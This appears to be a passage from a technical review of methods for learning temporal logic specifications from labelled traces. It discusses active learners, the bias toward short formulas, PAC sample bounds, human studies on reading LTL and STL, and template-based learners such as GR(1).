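Labels identify a formula quickly if the learner chooses the traces well. Roy and Huang build their LTLf learner around this. It goes through formula sizes in increasing order and maintains the version space, which it starts from ten labelled traces. At each size it does the following:

1. Enumerate the formulas of this size and add those consistent with all labels to the version space. The smallest formula found so far is the current hypothesis.
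2. Take another formula from the version space, called the *rival*.
3. Look for a *distinguishing trace*, on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If none exists, the two formulas mean the same, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, show the trace to the person, who labels it good or bad. Remove every formula that the label contradicts. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival replaces it.
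5. Repeat until the hypothesis has no distinguishable rival left, then go to the next size.

Either label in step 4 contradicts one of the two formulas, so no question is wasted.

To find a distinguishing trace, the learner first looks through a fixed list of short traces. If that fails, it uses *formula progression*, which rewrites a formula after each step into the condition that the rest of the trace must meet. Suppose the hypothesis is F d and the rival is F (p ∧ F d). After the step {d}, the first becomes "true" because the delivery has happened. The second is unchanged because the robot has not picked anything up. A trace that ends here satisfies the first formula and violates the second, so the learner can show {d}. The search tries shorter traces before longer ones. If it has checked every reachable pair of rewritten formulas without finding a difference, it stops, and the two formulas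 are proven equivalent.

If the person labels {d} as bad, F d is ruled out, assuming the label is correct. In the logistic illustration, three comparisons made F d only slightly less likely than its rival.

Later in the run that begins with {p} ; {d} (accepted) and {p, d} (rejected), the hypothesis is G (p → F X d), "a delivery comes at some step after every pickup". The rival is the intended formula, G (p → X (¬p U d)), which also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The learner shows the user {p} ; {p} ; {d}, the user rejects it, and the rival becomes the hypothesis. With the help of a hint, described below, the learner stops after 16 labelled traces, including the first two.

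#### How many labels it takes

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a program as the teacher. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of events over three propositions. Every run ended with a formula equivalent to the target, after an average of 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten.

| Target size | Average labels, including the initial ten | Range | Formulas generated (average) | Average time (s) |
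|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 10–13 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10–13 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 10–20 | 55,800 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 14–22 | 536,000 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 20.9 | 13–32 | 3,944,000 | 7.94 |

The proven upper bound on the number of questions is much weaker. It is one less than the number of different meanings in the searched class, because each label is guaranteed to rule out only one meaning. In practice a label rules out a large share of the candidates. The learner needed 20.9 labels for targets of size 7, while halving 3.9 million formulas until one is left takes 22 steps. Many of those formulas are equivalent, so there are fewer than 3.9 million different meanings. The largest run generated 5.1 million formulas.

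The order in which the learner considered rival formulas made little difference. When Roy and Huang put first the rivals whose distinguishing trace splits the version space most evenly, the learner needed 15.7 labels on average, compared with 16.2 when the smallest rivals came first.

The order matters much more if the learner stops when the first three rivals on its list are equivalent to the hypothesis. With the most similar rivals first, only 64 of 100 runs found the target, because the most similar formulas are often rewritings of the hypothesis. With the most different rivals first, or with the even-split order, all 100 runs found it.

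#### Only traces that can happen

The other 16 targets belong to four simulated environments, including an office, a taxi and a room with a locked door. For these targets, the learner asks only about behaviour that is possible in the environment. It needed an average of 2.5 labels beyond the initial ten. Every run again succeeded, meaning that the learned formula agreed with the target on all traces possible in the environment.

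Finding a formula that agrees with the intended one on every possible trace is a weaker kind of success than finding the intended formula itself. In the taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree on every possible trace, because a taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. No question can separate them, so the learner may return either. The difference would matter only if someone reused the formula elsewhere, for instance for a robot that can drop off the wrong parcel.

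Environments also make the shortcut riskier, because many formulas become equivalent once impossible traces are excluded. The learner discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run with an environment, compared with 12 to 20 without one. When the smallest rivals came first, the shortcut succeeded in only 40 of 80 runs, and in only 5 of 35 in the office.

A final check on random traces does not fix this. If a formula agrees with the person on 60 fresh random traces, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 5% of traces from the same source. On free traces this check caught all 44 of the shortcut's failures. In the environments it caught only 3 of 135, because a robot moving at random rarely does anything that would reveal the difference between the two formulas. The wrong formulas that passed disagreed with their targets on at most 0.2% of random runs, but a planner may produce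 exactly those runs because it looks for the least-effort behaviour the formula allows. The check also takes 60 labels, several times the number of questions needed to determine which formula was right.

#### Hints in ordinary language

Labels don't include reasons, so Roy and Huang also let the learner ask for one, at two levels. At the first level, it asks for the type of problem: something undesired happens, something required is missing, events come in the wrong order, a task remains unfinished, or something happens too often or too rarely. At the second, it asks for the requirement itself. For "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", the hint is the formula G (p → F d). The hint need not be the whole target, but every good trace should satisfy it. In the example run, this hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

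The learner can use a hint to *rank* the rivals, putting formulas of the suggested kind first, or to *prune* the search to those formulas and consider others only if none is consistent with the labels. The table shows the results for first-level hints when the learner compares all rivals.

| Hint | Labels, free traces | Target found | Labels, environments | Target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 12.5 | 80 of 80 |
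| Correct, ranking | 16.0 | 100 | 12.4 | 80 |
| Correct, pruning | 14.6 | 100 | 10.5 | 80 |
| Wrong, ranking | 15.7 | 100 | 12.6 | 80 |
| Wrong, pruning | 13.7 | 74 | 8.8 | 43 |

Pruning with a correct hint saves about two labels but requires at least one extra question, which is probably harder than labelling a trace. A wrong hint can exclude the target for good, because the learner widens its search only when no consistent formula remains, and there is often a consistent formula of the wrong kind. The lower label count in the last row is therefore not an advantage, since many of those runs ended early with the wrong formula. Correct second-level hints also saved about two labels, but with wrong ones only 58 of 100 runs on free traces found the target.

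Some of these failures are harmless. In one, the target was G F a, the wrong hint was F a, and the learner returned F G a. As the first section explained, the target and the returned formula both mean "a holds at the last step" on a finite trace. They differ only on the empty trace.

#### Where the method is untested

The simulated teacher never made a mistake. With a real person, one wrong label would permanently remove the intended formula from the version space. The learner would then either run out of formulas or, worse, settle on a wrong one that fits every label. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with people to future work. A natural fix would be to give a contradicted formula less weight instead of deleting it, as in the logistic illustration, though this would require more questions.

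The experiments also assumed that the size of the target was known to within one. A user would not know this, and searching larger sizes takes a lot of time and memory. With three propositions and a size limit of 9, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A SAT-based version of the learner needs much less memory because it does not store the formulas, but only 2 of 8 runs at this limit finished within ten minutes. In all 8 runs, the solver had already found a correct hypothesis and spent the remaining time ruling out rivals one encoding at a time. Each formula has as many encodings as there are ways to number its nodes.

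### Learners that need a checker

Most earlier active learners also use *equivalence queries*, which ask whether a formula is exactly right and, if not, for a trace on which it fails. Camacho and McIlraith's learner finds the smallest LTLf formula consistent with the examples and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the learner adds the counterexample and solves a new SAT problem. L\* and the learner of Shah and colleagues also need equivalence queries, though in practice testing random traces can approximate them.

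A person who can't write a formula probably can't answer an equivalence query either. They would have to read the formula correctly, which *Little Tricky Logic* found to be difficult, and then think of a trace it gets wrong. With distinguishing traces, the computer finds the traces and the person only judges them. However, this loses a check from outside the searched class. If the true formula has size 9 and the search stops at 8, a correct answer to an equivalence query would reveal the error, but the version-space learner may run out of rival formulas and stop.

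*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alexis Linard and Jana Tůmová, 2020) describes a learner for signals that questions the system under test instead of a person. According to Roy and Huang, it maintains a decision tree, generates signals to label, and answers equivalence queries by measuring the distance to the target. This suits an engineer who wants a formula for how an existing machine behaves, but not someone whose goal exists only in their head, because there is no target to measure against. Its convergence is also supported only by experiments, not by a proof.

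### Starting from a description in words

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, distinguishes two ways to obtain a formula. The user can state it, either directly or through structured English, a graphical interface, or a language model that translates ordinary sentences. Alternatively, an algorithm can learn it from examples. Several methods combine the two by proposing formulas from the user's description and choosing among them based on the user's answers to questions.

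Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, start from one example trace and a description of a robot's task. A solver generates several candidate LTL formulas, and the user judges behaviours on which the formulas differ. Gavran and colleagues report that their system, LtlTalk, needs only a few questions. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) learns STL formulas in a similar way, from a description, a few demonstrations and the user's answers to questions. More recently, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, used a large language model to help learn automata, and report that adding language to demonstrations considerably reduced the data needed.

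Choosing from a short list of candidate formulas takes very few questions. Suppose a translator turns "pick up, then deliver" into four formulas. The table gives their values on three short traces.

| Candidate | {p, d} | ∅ | {d} ; {p} |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p ∧ F d | true | false | true |
| F (p ∧ F d) | true | false | false |
| F (p ∧ X F d) | false | false | false |
| G (p → X (¬p U d)) | false | true | false |

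The learner needs only two labels to choose between the formulas. It first asks whether picking up and delivering in the same step is acceptable. If it is, the label for the trace {d} ; {p} distinguishes the first two formulas. If not, the learner asks whether the robot may do nothing at all, and the answer distinguishes the last two.

The learner can find the right formula only if the list contains it. Suppose the user means G (p → X F d), which requires a later delivery after every pickup but lets the robot collect several parcels first. The user rejects {p, d} and accepts ∅, and the learner returns the fourth formula, which forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The trace {p} ; {p} ; {d} would have exposed the mistake, but the learner never asked about it because the two answers had already ruled out the other three candidates. Roy and Huang raise this objection to the method of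 Gavran and colleagues, which computes its candidates once and adds none as answers come in. Their results on hints suggest a safer way to use a description, whether a person or a language model translates it. The learner can try the proposed formulas first but keep all the others in the version space, so that a bad translation adds a few questions but does not rule out the right formula.

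## What the preference for short formulas does to the result

Nearly all the learners described so far favour short formulas. The SAT-based ones try sizes in increasing order, and the choice model in the previous section penalised each formula for its length. Some preference is unavoidable, because labels alone never determine a unique formula. Every sample without contradictions has a consistent formula that only restates the data, and a learner with no preference could return it.

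### The formula that lists the differences

Neider and Gavran construct it from pairs of traces. For a good trace α and a bad trace β, find the first step at which they differ, and let φ(α, β) state something that is true of α at that step and false of β, with one X for every step before it. Then take the conjunction of φ(α, β) over all bad traces β, and join the conjunctions for all good traces α with ∨:

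⋁ (α good) ⋀ (β bad) φ(α, β)

Every good trace satisfies its own conjunction. Every bad trace β violates φ(α, β) for each α, so it violates all the conjunctions. (Neider and Gavran work with infinite traces. A finite trace may end before it differs from the other one, and φ then has to refer to a step that only one of them has.)

Suppose the robot should pick up a parcel and deliver it later, the good traces are {p} ; {d} and {p} ; ∅ ; {d} and ∅ ; {p} ; {d}, and the bad ones are {p} ; ∅ and {d} ; {p} and ∅ ; {d}. The construction gives

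(X d ∧ p ∧ p) ∨ (X X d ∧ p ∧ p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬d ∧ X p)

This formula has 21 nodes and classifies all six traces correctly. But it accepts ∅ ; {p}, in which the robot picks up a parcel and never delivers it, and it rejects {p} ; ∅ ; ∅ ; {d}, which is one step slower than a good trace. With 100 good and 100 bad traces there are 10,000 pairs, so a formula built the same way has at least 19,999 nodes. Neider and Gavran say that such formulas overfit and are of little help in practice.

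Neider and Roy print the formula with ∧ and ∨ swapped. On the six traces above, that version wrongly accepts {p} ; ∅ and wrongly rejects ∅ ; {p} ; {d}.

### Six traces, one at a time

A learner that returns the smallest consistent formula behaves quite differently on the same data. Suppose the target is F (p ∧ F d) and the learner may use X, F, G, U, ∧, ∨ and →, with negation only on propositions, as in Roy and Huang's learner. The table starts with two traces and adds the others in turn. It leaves out equivalent rewritings, such as F X d for X F d.

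| Trace added | Label | Smallest consistent formulas | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p} ; {d} and {p} ; ∅ | good and bad | F d, X d | 2 |
| {d} ; {p} | bad | X d | 2 |
| {p} ; ∅ ; {d} | good | X F d, F G d | 3 |
| ∅ ; {d} | bad | p ∧ F d | 4 |
| ∅ ; {p} ; {d} | good | F (p ∧ F d) | 5 |

The wrong order in {d} ; {p} eliminates F d. The learner doesn't yet need a condition about the pickup, because X d, "deliver at step 1", already rejects the new trace. The slower delivery in the next row eliminates X d. Its replacements, "deliver at some step after the first" and "deliver at the last step", still don't mention the pickup, although four traces now contain one. The learner has to include p only after ∅ ; {d}, a delivery with no pickup. It then requires the pickup at step 0, because every good trace so far began with one. The last trace removes that restriction. The target is then the only consistent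 formula of size 5, apart from the same formula with its two conjuncts swapped, and no smaller formula is consistent.

Six traces were enough because each new one was chosen to rule out the current answer. Traces in a recorded sample are not chosen this way. If all 50 good runs in a log began with a pickup, nothing would lead the learner to reject p ∧ F d.

The target itself may also be incomplete. F (p ∧ F d) accepts {d} ; {p} ; {d}, in which the robot first tries to deliver a parcel it doesn't have. Someone who objects to this may have meant ¬d U (p ∧ F d), which is also consistent with all six traces. But that formula has size 6, so the learner won't return it until a person labels {d} ; {p} ; {d}, or a similar trace, as bad.

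If φ ∧ ψ and φ are both consistent with the sample, then φ ∧ ψ is not the smallest consistent formula. So if the smallest formula is a conjunction, each clause must reject at least one bad trace that all the other clauses accept. Learning a task with ten separate safety rules therefore requires at least ten bad traces, each of which breaks one rule and respects the other nine. Such traces may be hard to collect, since a run that goes badly wrong often breaks several rules at once. If no recorded robot entered the restricted area r, then adding G ¬r only makes the formula longer, and no smallest formula will contain it as a clause.

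When a sample has no bad traces, choosing the strongest formula leads to the opposite error from choosing the shortest. It adds any condition that fits within the size bound, even if the task doesn't require it. Neither criterion determines whether a condition that no trace tests is part of the task.

The preference for short formulas is also useful because it usually leads the learner to leave out irrelevant propositions, such as the extra one in Neider and Gavran's samples.

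### Ties, node counts and operators

In two rows of the table, formulas with different meanings tie for smallest. Neider and Gavran's learner returns whichever one the SAT solver finds, while Roy and Huang's enumerator breaks ties by a fixed textual order. In both cases, a choice unrelated to the task can determine whether the robot may pause between pickup and delivery.

When formulas with the same meaning tie, the choice between them changes only what a person reads. Roy and Huang ran an enumerating version and a SAT-based version of their learner on 20 targets, with five random seeds each. Both versions found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. The enumerating version returned the target as originally written in 85 of its 100 runs. The SAT-based version did so in only 50, because it doesn't apply the enumerating version's simplification rules.

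The rule for counting nodes can also determine which formula is chosen. Roy and Huang's example run begins with a good trace {p} ; {d} and a bad trace {p, d}. If a negated proposition counts as one node, the smallest consistent formula is ¬d, which forbids a delivery at step 0. If negation counts as a separate node, as it does for Neider and Gavran, ¬d has size 2 and ties with X d, which requires a delivery at step 1.

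The choice of operators matters at least as much. The table shows what different learners return for the first traces of the example above.

| Operators besides ∧, ∨ and → | After {p} ; {d} (good) and {p} ; ∅ (bad) | After {d} ; {p} (bad) and {p} ; ∅ ; {d} (good) as well |
|---|---|---|
| X, F, G, U | F d or X d | X F d or F G d |
| X only | X d | X (d ∨ X d) and possibly others of size 5 |
| U only | p U d or ¬d U d | no formula of size 3 or less |

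In the second row, a learner without F has to list the steps at which a delivery may happen. X (d ∨ X d) allows steps 1 and 2, so it rejects a delivery at step 3, which the formulas in the first row accept. In the third row, p U d means that the robot picks something up at every step until it delivers, which is a strange instruction, while ¬d U d is just a longer way to write F d. The two formulas tie because the learner has no operator for "eventually".

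The same condition can have a short formula in one language and a long one in another. Adding an operator for "p comes before d" shortens the formula for that condition, so the learner will find it from fewer traces.

### What a consistent formula guarantees

Learning theory gives one precise reason to trust a consistent formula from a small class. Leslie Valiant introduced the framework in 1984, and it later became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Suppose someone draws m traces independently from some source and labels them correctly, and the learner returns a consistent formula from a class H that it fixed before seeing them. The error of a formula is the fraction of traces from that source that it labels wrongly. The argument has three steps:

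1. Take one formula whose error is more than ε. It agrees with all m traces with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains |H| formulas. The probability that any formula with such a large error agrees with all m traces is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if m is at least (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Roy and Huang's largest run in their main experiments generated 5.1 million candidate formulas. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (ln 5,100,000 + ln 20) / 0.05, or 369 traces. With that many traces, the returned formula has an error of at most 0.05 with a probability of at least 0.95.

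| Size limit | Formulas generated | Traces needed for ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 166 |
| 6 | 55,800 | 279 |
| 8 | up to 5.1 million | 369 |
| 9 | 31.4 million | 406 |

The number of traces needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of formulas. If each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by 7, each one adds about 39 traces. Testing a single formula chosen in advance takes 60 traces at the same settings. The other 309 are needed because the learner uses the same sample to choose among 5.1 million formulas.

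#### Where the guarantee comes from

The three steps don't use the size of the returned formula, so the guarantee is the same for the shortest consistent formula in H, the longest, or one picked at random. It holds because H is small and the learner fixed it in advance. Any other such list of 5.1 million formulas would give the same guarantee, for example a list of long but typical requirements written by an expert.

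Shortness does matter when the learner doesn't know the right size limit. The learner can divide δ among the sizes beforehand, giving size n a share of δ / (n(n + 1)) so that the shares add up to δ. A formula of size 8 then needs about 455 traces instead of 369, and a smaller formula needs fewer. But the smaller formula has this advantage only because there are few formulas of its size and the learner chose this ordering in advance. A company could give its own standard rules the same advantage, however long they were, by putting them first in the ordering.

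This argument gives no useful guarantee for the formula that lists the differences, because that formula grows with the sample. For 100 good and 100 bad traces, it has at least 19,999 nodes. If the number of formulas grows like 7 to the power of the size, the bound requires about 780,000 traces, but the sample contains 200. Adding traces makes the formula longer, which raises the required number further.

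#### What it does not cover

The guarantee covers only new traces from the same source as the sample. Suppose that deliveries without a prior pickup make up one in a thousand of the robot's recorded runs. F d and F (p ∧ F d) disagree only on those runs, so F d has an error of 0.1%. There is a 69% chance that a sample of 369 traces contains none of them. In that case F d is consistent with the sample, and the preference for short formulas favours it over the longer target. If a planner then looks for the quickest way to satisfy F d, the robot will drive straight to the drop-off without a parcel every time. F d has an error of 100% on the planner's runs, which does not contradict the bound because those runs come from a different source.

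Roy and Huang's check on random traces shows how small such errors can be. In simulated environments, it caught 3 of 135 wrong formulas with 60 random runs per formula and only 21 with 300. Those 21 were all 15 in the environments with a locked door, 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in the taxi environment. Lowering the bound for the whole class to an error of 0.2%, the level of the formulas the check missed, would take about 9,200 labelled traces, far more than anyone would label by hand.

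### How often the smallest formula is the target

A formula with a small error can still be the wrong formula, and few experiments measure how often a learner recovers the right one. The large benchmark of Bathie and colleagues, for instance, checks only whether the learned formula is consistent with the labelled traces.

For very small cases, one can calculate the answer. Take the target F d and traces of three steps over d alone, with all eight traces equally likely. The chance that F d is the only smallest consistent formula is:

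| Random traces | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d is the only smallest formula | 6% | 59% | 93% | 99.7% |

The competing formula that takes longest to rule out is F ¬d, "at some step there is no delivery". It differs from F d on only two of the eight traces, the one with a delivery at every step and the one with none.

Longer traces make this problem much worse. With ten steps, F d and F ¬d still differ on only two traces, but out of 1,024. After 369 random traces, there is a 49% chance that neither of the two has appeared, so the formulas still tie. Either formula satisfies the bound, since they disagree on only 0.2% of traces. Adding random traces therefore helps much less than it seems to. A few traces close to the boundary between good and bad, such as an otherwise normal run with no delivery, help more than hundreds of random ones.

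Neider and Gavran's decision trees, which combine smallest formulas learned from subsets of the sample, give indirect evidence about the effect of sample size. With their default way of choosing subsets, the average tree had 3.05 inner nodes for subsets of size 3, 1.47 for size 6 and 1.2 for size 10. A single formula learned from a subset was therefore enough to separate the entire sample increasingly often as the subsets grew. However, 8 of the 192 runs timed out at the largest subset size and none at the smallest, so the average for size 10 may leave out harder cases. A formula that separates the sample also need not be the target.

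Roy and Huang's learner started with ten random traces. For some targets of sizes 2, 3 and 5, it needed no more labels, because those traces already determined the target's meaning within the class of formulas it searched. For every target of size 6 or 7, it needed at least three more labels.

#### Samples with errors

The preference for short formulas does more harm when the traces contain mistakes. Fahim and colleagues generated traces from six known formulas, corrupted them, and gave them to the MaxSAT learner of Gaglione and colleagues, which returns a smallest formula within a set error tolerance. The table shows the results.

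| Target | Size | Formula returned | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| F x₀ | 2 | x₀ | 1 |
| G ¬x₀ | 2 | G x₀ | 2 |
| G (x₁ → G x₀) | 5 | ¬x₁ | 1 |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | 6 | x₁ | 1 |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | 6 | x₁ | 1 |
| (G ¬x₀) ∨ F (x₀ ∧ F x₁) | 8 | X x₀ | 2 |

All six learned formulas are wrong. Five are shorter than the target, and the other means nearly the opposite of it. In four, the learner dropped every temporal operator and kept a statement about step 0.

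The tolerance probably explains part of this. Fahim and colleagues set it between 14% and 25%, so the learner could ignore up to that share of the traces. A smallest formula can then omit even a condition that the sample tests, as long as only a few traces test it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the tolerance, the corrupted steps and the preference for small size. It also doesn't vary the number of traces, so it can't show whether more data would have helped.

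### Whether short formulas are readable

If the bound doesn't single out short formulas, the remaining argument for them is that people can read them and notice mistakes. Neider and Gavran give this as a reason to spend effort on finding the smallest formula, and they describe decision trees as easy for people to understand. Fahim and colleagues likewise say shorter formulas are generally easier to interpret, but neither group tested this on readers.

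Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connect temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed that formal specifications are interpretable. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the formulas. Aasi and colleagues made the one explicit attempt to make learned formulas more readable, a method for concise decision trees, but they didn't test it on people either.

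#### Reading LTL

The idea for *Little Tricky Logic* came from a talk on robot planning, in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study covers three skills: translating a formula into English, translating English into a formula, and deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula. It had four rounds over two years:

- 90 students in a course on applied logic, who answered translation questions and also wrote new ones
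- 57 students in the next year's course, with 19 questions each
- 29 researchers who had used LTL before, 22 of them working on formal methods, with nine questions each
- 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud, so that the interviewer could separate slips from real misconceptions

The formulas were short and described simple things, such as a panel with three lights. People still made errors on all three skills, and the researchers' errors were similar to the students'. Translating English into LTL caused the most errors. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants misunderstood F and U, and ignored or wrongly inserted F and G, but tended to do well at translating formulas into English.

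This supports learning formulas from examples, since it spares people from writing formulas, the part they find hardest. It also gives some support to the claim that people can read a short formula. But the participants all had some training in LTL, and they only had to say what a formula meant, whereas someone checking a learned formula must also decide whether it describes the task they had in mind.

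#### Checking an STL formula

Siu and colleagues tested something closer to that. Their 62 participants included members of the public and formal methods researchers. Each saw 30 situations in a grid-based game of capture the flag, with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They first received an explanation of the notation and answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned money for correct answers.

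The participants answered an average of 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Neither the length nor the depth of a specification significantly predicted correct answers. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and were two to four levels deep. Presentation, whether as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, was not a significant predictor either, which is some evidence against Neider and Gavran's view of trees, at least for STL. The experiment is weaker evidence about length, because it included no very short specifications. A formula with five nodes may well be easier to check than one with 50.

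Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar tended to be overconfident. Across all participants, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

The most important result for learned formulas is that people were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan, which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. A specification that allows a losing plan lacks a necessary condition, which is also the typical fault of a smallest consistent formula. F d, for example, is very short and readable to anyone who knows the notation, and every good run of the parcel robot satisfies it. Checking it against good runs therefore reveals nothing wrong. To find the fault, a reader has to think, without help, of a bad run that also satisfies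 the formula.

Older studies had similar findings. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues on Z, another formal specification language. Trained computer scientists in these experiments often used everyday reasoning habits instead of logic, especially when a specification referred to real-world things. Names such as "pickup" and "deliver" make a formula easier to read, but they may also lead a reader to assume conditions that aren't there. In another study of Z, by Andreas Bollin and colleagues, students on a specification course recognised 89% of the symbols correctly but correctly interpreted only 79% of the implications and 63% of the incomplete operations.

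Being able to read a short formula is therefore a weak safeguard against the errors that preferring short formulas introduces. Showing readers a trace the formula accepts, such as the single step {d}, and asking whether it is acceptable would expose the missing pickup without requiring them to know logic. Neither *Little Tricky Logic* nor Siu and colleagues tested how reliably people judge traces against a goal of their own, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

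## How the template limits what can be learned

A template excludes every formula that doesn't fit it, so the learner cannot return one of those formulas however many traces are available. A preference for short formulas only ranks the candidates. Users can specify the whole formula except for one number, leave its form completely open, or choose something in between, and the same traces lead to different results depending on how much they specify.

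### From a missing number to free syntax

Suppose the parcel robot works an endless shift and staff load its parcels, so p now means "the robot receives a parcel". The two good traces are {p} ; {d} repeated forever and {p} ; ∅ ; {d} repeated forever. The robot never delivers anything in the two bad traces, which are {p} ; ∅ repeated forever and {p} repeated forever.

| The user fixes | Template | Result |
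|---|---|---|
| everything except a number | G (p → F[0,k] d) | G (p → F[0,2] d) |
| the operators | G (a → F b) | G (p → F d) |
| one operator | G ? | G F d |
| a family of formulas | G F a → G F b | G F p → G F d |
| nothing | any LTL formula | F d |

In the first row, F[0,*k*] *d* means "deliver within *k* steps". Every *k* of 2 or more fits, and 2 is the tightest bound. In the fourth row, *a* must describe the staff and *b* the robot. The third and fifth rows each show the smallest formula that fits.

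The five formulas agree on the four traces but disagree on other behaviours. A robot that takes three steps to make each delivery violates only the first formula. A robot that delivers one parcel and then rests forever violates only G F d. A robot that delivers one parcel and then receives another at every step without delivering again satisfies only F d. Every row uses the same traces, so these differences come entirely from the template.

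#### Blank propositions

Neider and Roy use the term *property type* for a template with fixed operators and blank propositions. In 2015, Caroline Lemieux, Dennis Park and Ivan Beschastnikh built Texada, a tool that takes a property type and a set of recorded runs and finds the ways of filling the blanks that make the formula true of every run. The search is finite because the number of propositions is finite.

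In 1998, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of requirements that engineers often write. Many property types come from it, including *response* ("every a leads to a later b") and *precedence* ("a happens only after b"). Ankit Shah's Bayesian learner builds its formulas by joining such patterns with ∧.

#### Blank operators and subformulas

*Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (Lutz, Neider and Roy, 2022) allows larger gaps in the template. A *sketch* is an LTL formula with placeholders, each of which can stand for a one-argument operator, a two-argument operator or a whole subformula. An engineer who knows that something must follow every request, but not how to write that part in LTL, can enter G (p → ?), where p stands for a request, and supply examples.

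A missing subformula can have any size, so trying candidates in turn would never prove that none works. Lutz and colleagues avoid this by asking at which steps of the traces the missing subformula must be true, instead of asking what it is. These truth values have to meet two conditions:

- Together with the fixed part of the sketch, they give every trace its correct label.
- Two steps with identical futures have the same value, because LTL only looks forward.

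Some formula produces any values that meet both conditions, because the difference-listing formula from the previous section can separate the futures where the blank must be true from those where it must be false. A SAT solver can therefore decide whether the sketch has a consistent completion by searching a finite table. The problem is in NP, and Lutz and colleagues leave open whether it is NP-hard.

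#### Fragments

A fragment restricts formulas to a family. Scarlet's directed formulas are one example, chosen to speed up the search. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is another, chosen for what engineers do with the formula afterwards. Its formulas have the shape

(α ∧ G β ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (γ ∧ G δ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₙ)

The left side of a GR(1) formula lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the system guarantees in return. Each letter stands for a combination of propositions without temporal operators, except that β and δ may refer to the next step. Software can construct a controller from a GR(1) formula in time polynomial in the number of states, whereas for LTL in general the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

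### What a template saves

#### Traces

Over ten propositions, G (a → F b) has 10 × 9 = 90 instances with distinct a and b. The sample bound from the previous section, for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, is then (ln 90 + ln 20) / 0.05, or 150 traces. For the 5.1 million formulas in Roy and Huang's largest main run it was 369. (That run had only three propositions. With ten, the count would grow by a factor of at most 123, which adds at most about 96 traces.)

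Reducing millions of candidates to 90 therefore saves just 219 traces, because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

The saving in traces also disappears quickly if the learner may join several instances with ∧. Learning two clauses of the form G (a → F b) takes 226 traces and learning five takes 412, more than the unrestricted class of small formulas requires. A template with many optional clauses can therefore define a very large class.

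#### Search time

Checking 90 formulas takes a fraction of a second. With larger templates, the time depends on how the learner uses the restriction, as Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*. Their tool, GR1MINE, builds the F's and G's of GR(1) directly into its SAT encoding and searches only for the propositional parts. It starts with one or more assumptions and guarantees, then tries larger parts, keeping what the solver has learned from each failed attempt.

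They compared it with ATLAS, a learner that accepts any condition on the formula's shape. They ran ATLAS once without restrictions and once restricted to a simple GR(1) shape, G F J → G F K. Each task had 20 good and 20 bad traces of six stored steps, and the time limit was three minutes.

| | GR1MINE | ATLAS, any LTL | ATLAS, GR(1) shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, 60 GR(1) hardware specifications | 60 | 33 | 22 |
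| Solved, 60 other specifications | 38 | 18 | 1 |
| Returned formulas that some controller can satisfy | 98 of 98 | 39 of 51 | 23 of 23 |

ATLAS solved fewer tasks when restricted to a GR(1) template. It still encodes all of LTL and adds the template as an extra constraint, which gives the solver more work. The comparison comes from the developers of GR1MINE, but the ATLAS results with and without the template show that a smaller class of formulas isn't automatically faster to search.

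The last row of the table shows a different benefit. For one hardware specification, unrestricted ATLAS returned F x₁₆, where x₁₆ is a request from an outside sender. A controller cannot force the sender to make a request, so it cannot guarantee this formula. The traces record that requests occurred but not who caused them. In GR1MINE, the user says which propositions belong to the environment, so a request can appear as something the system waits for but not something it must bring about.

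#### Search time with noisy labels

Templates also make probabilistic search practical. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) uses seven templates, including "always a", "eventually a", "a until b", response and precedence. Each candidate formula is a conjunction of instances of one template.

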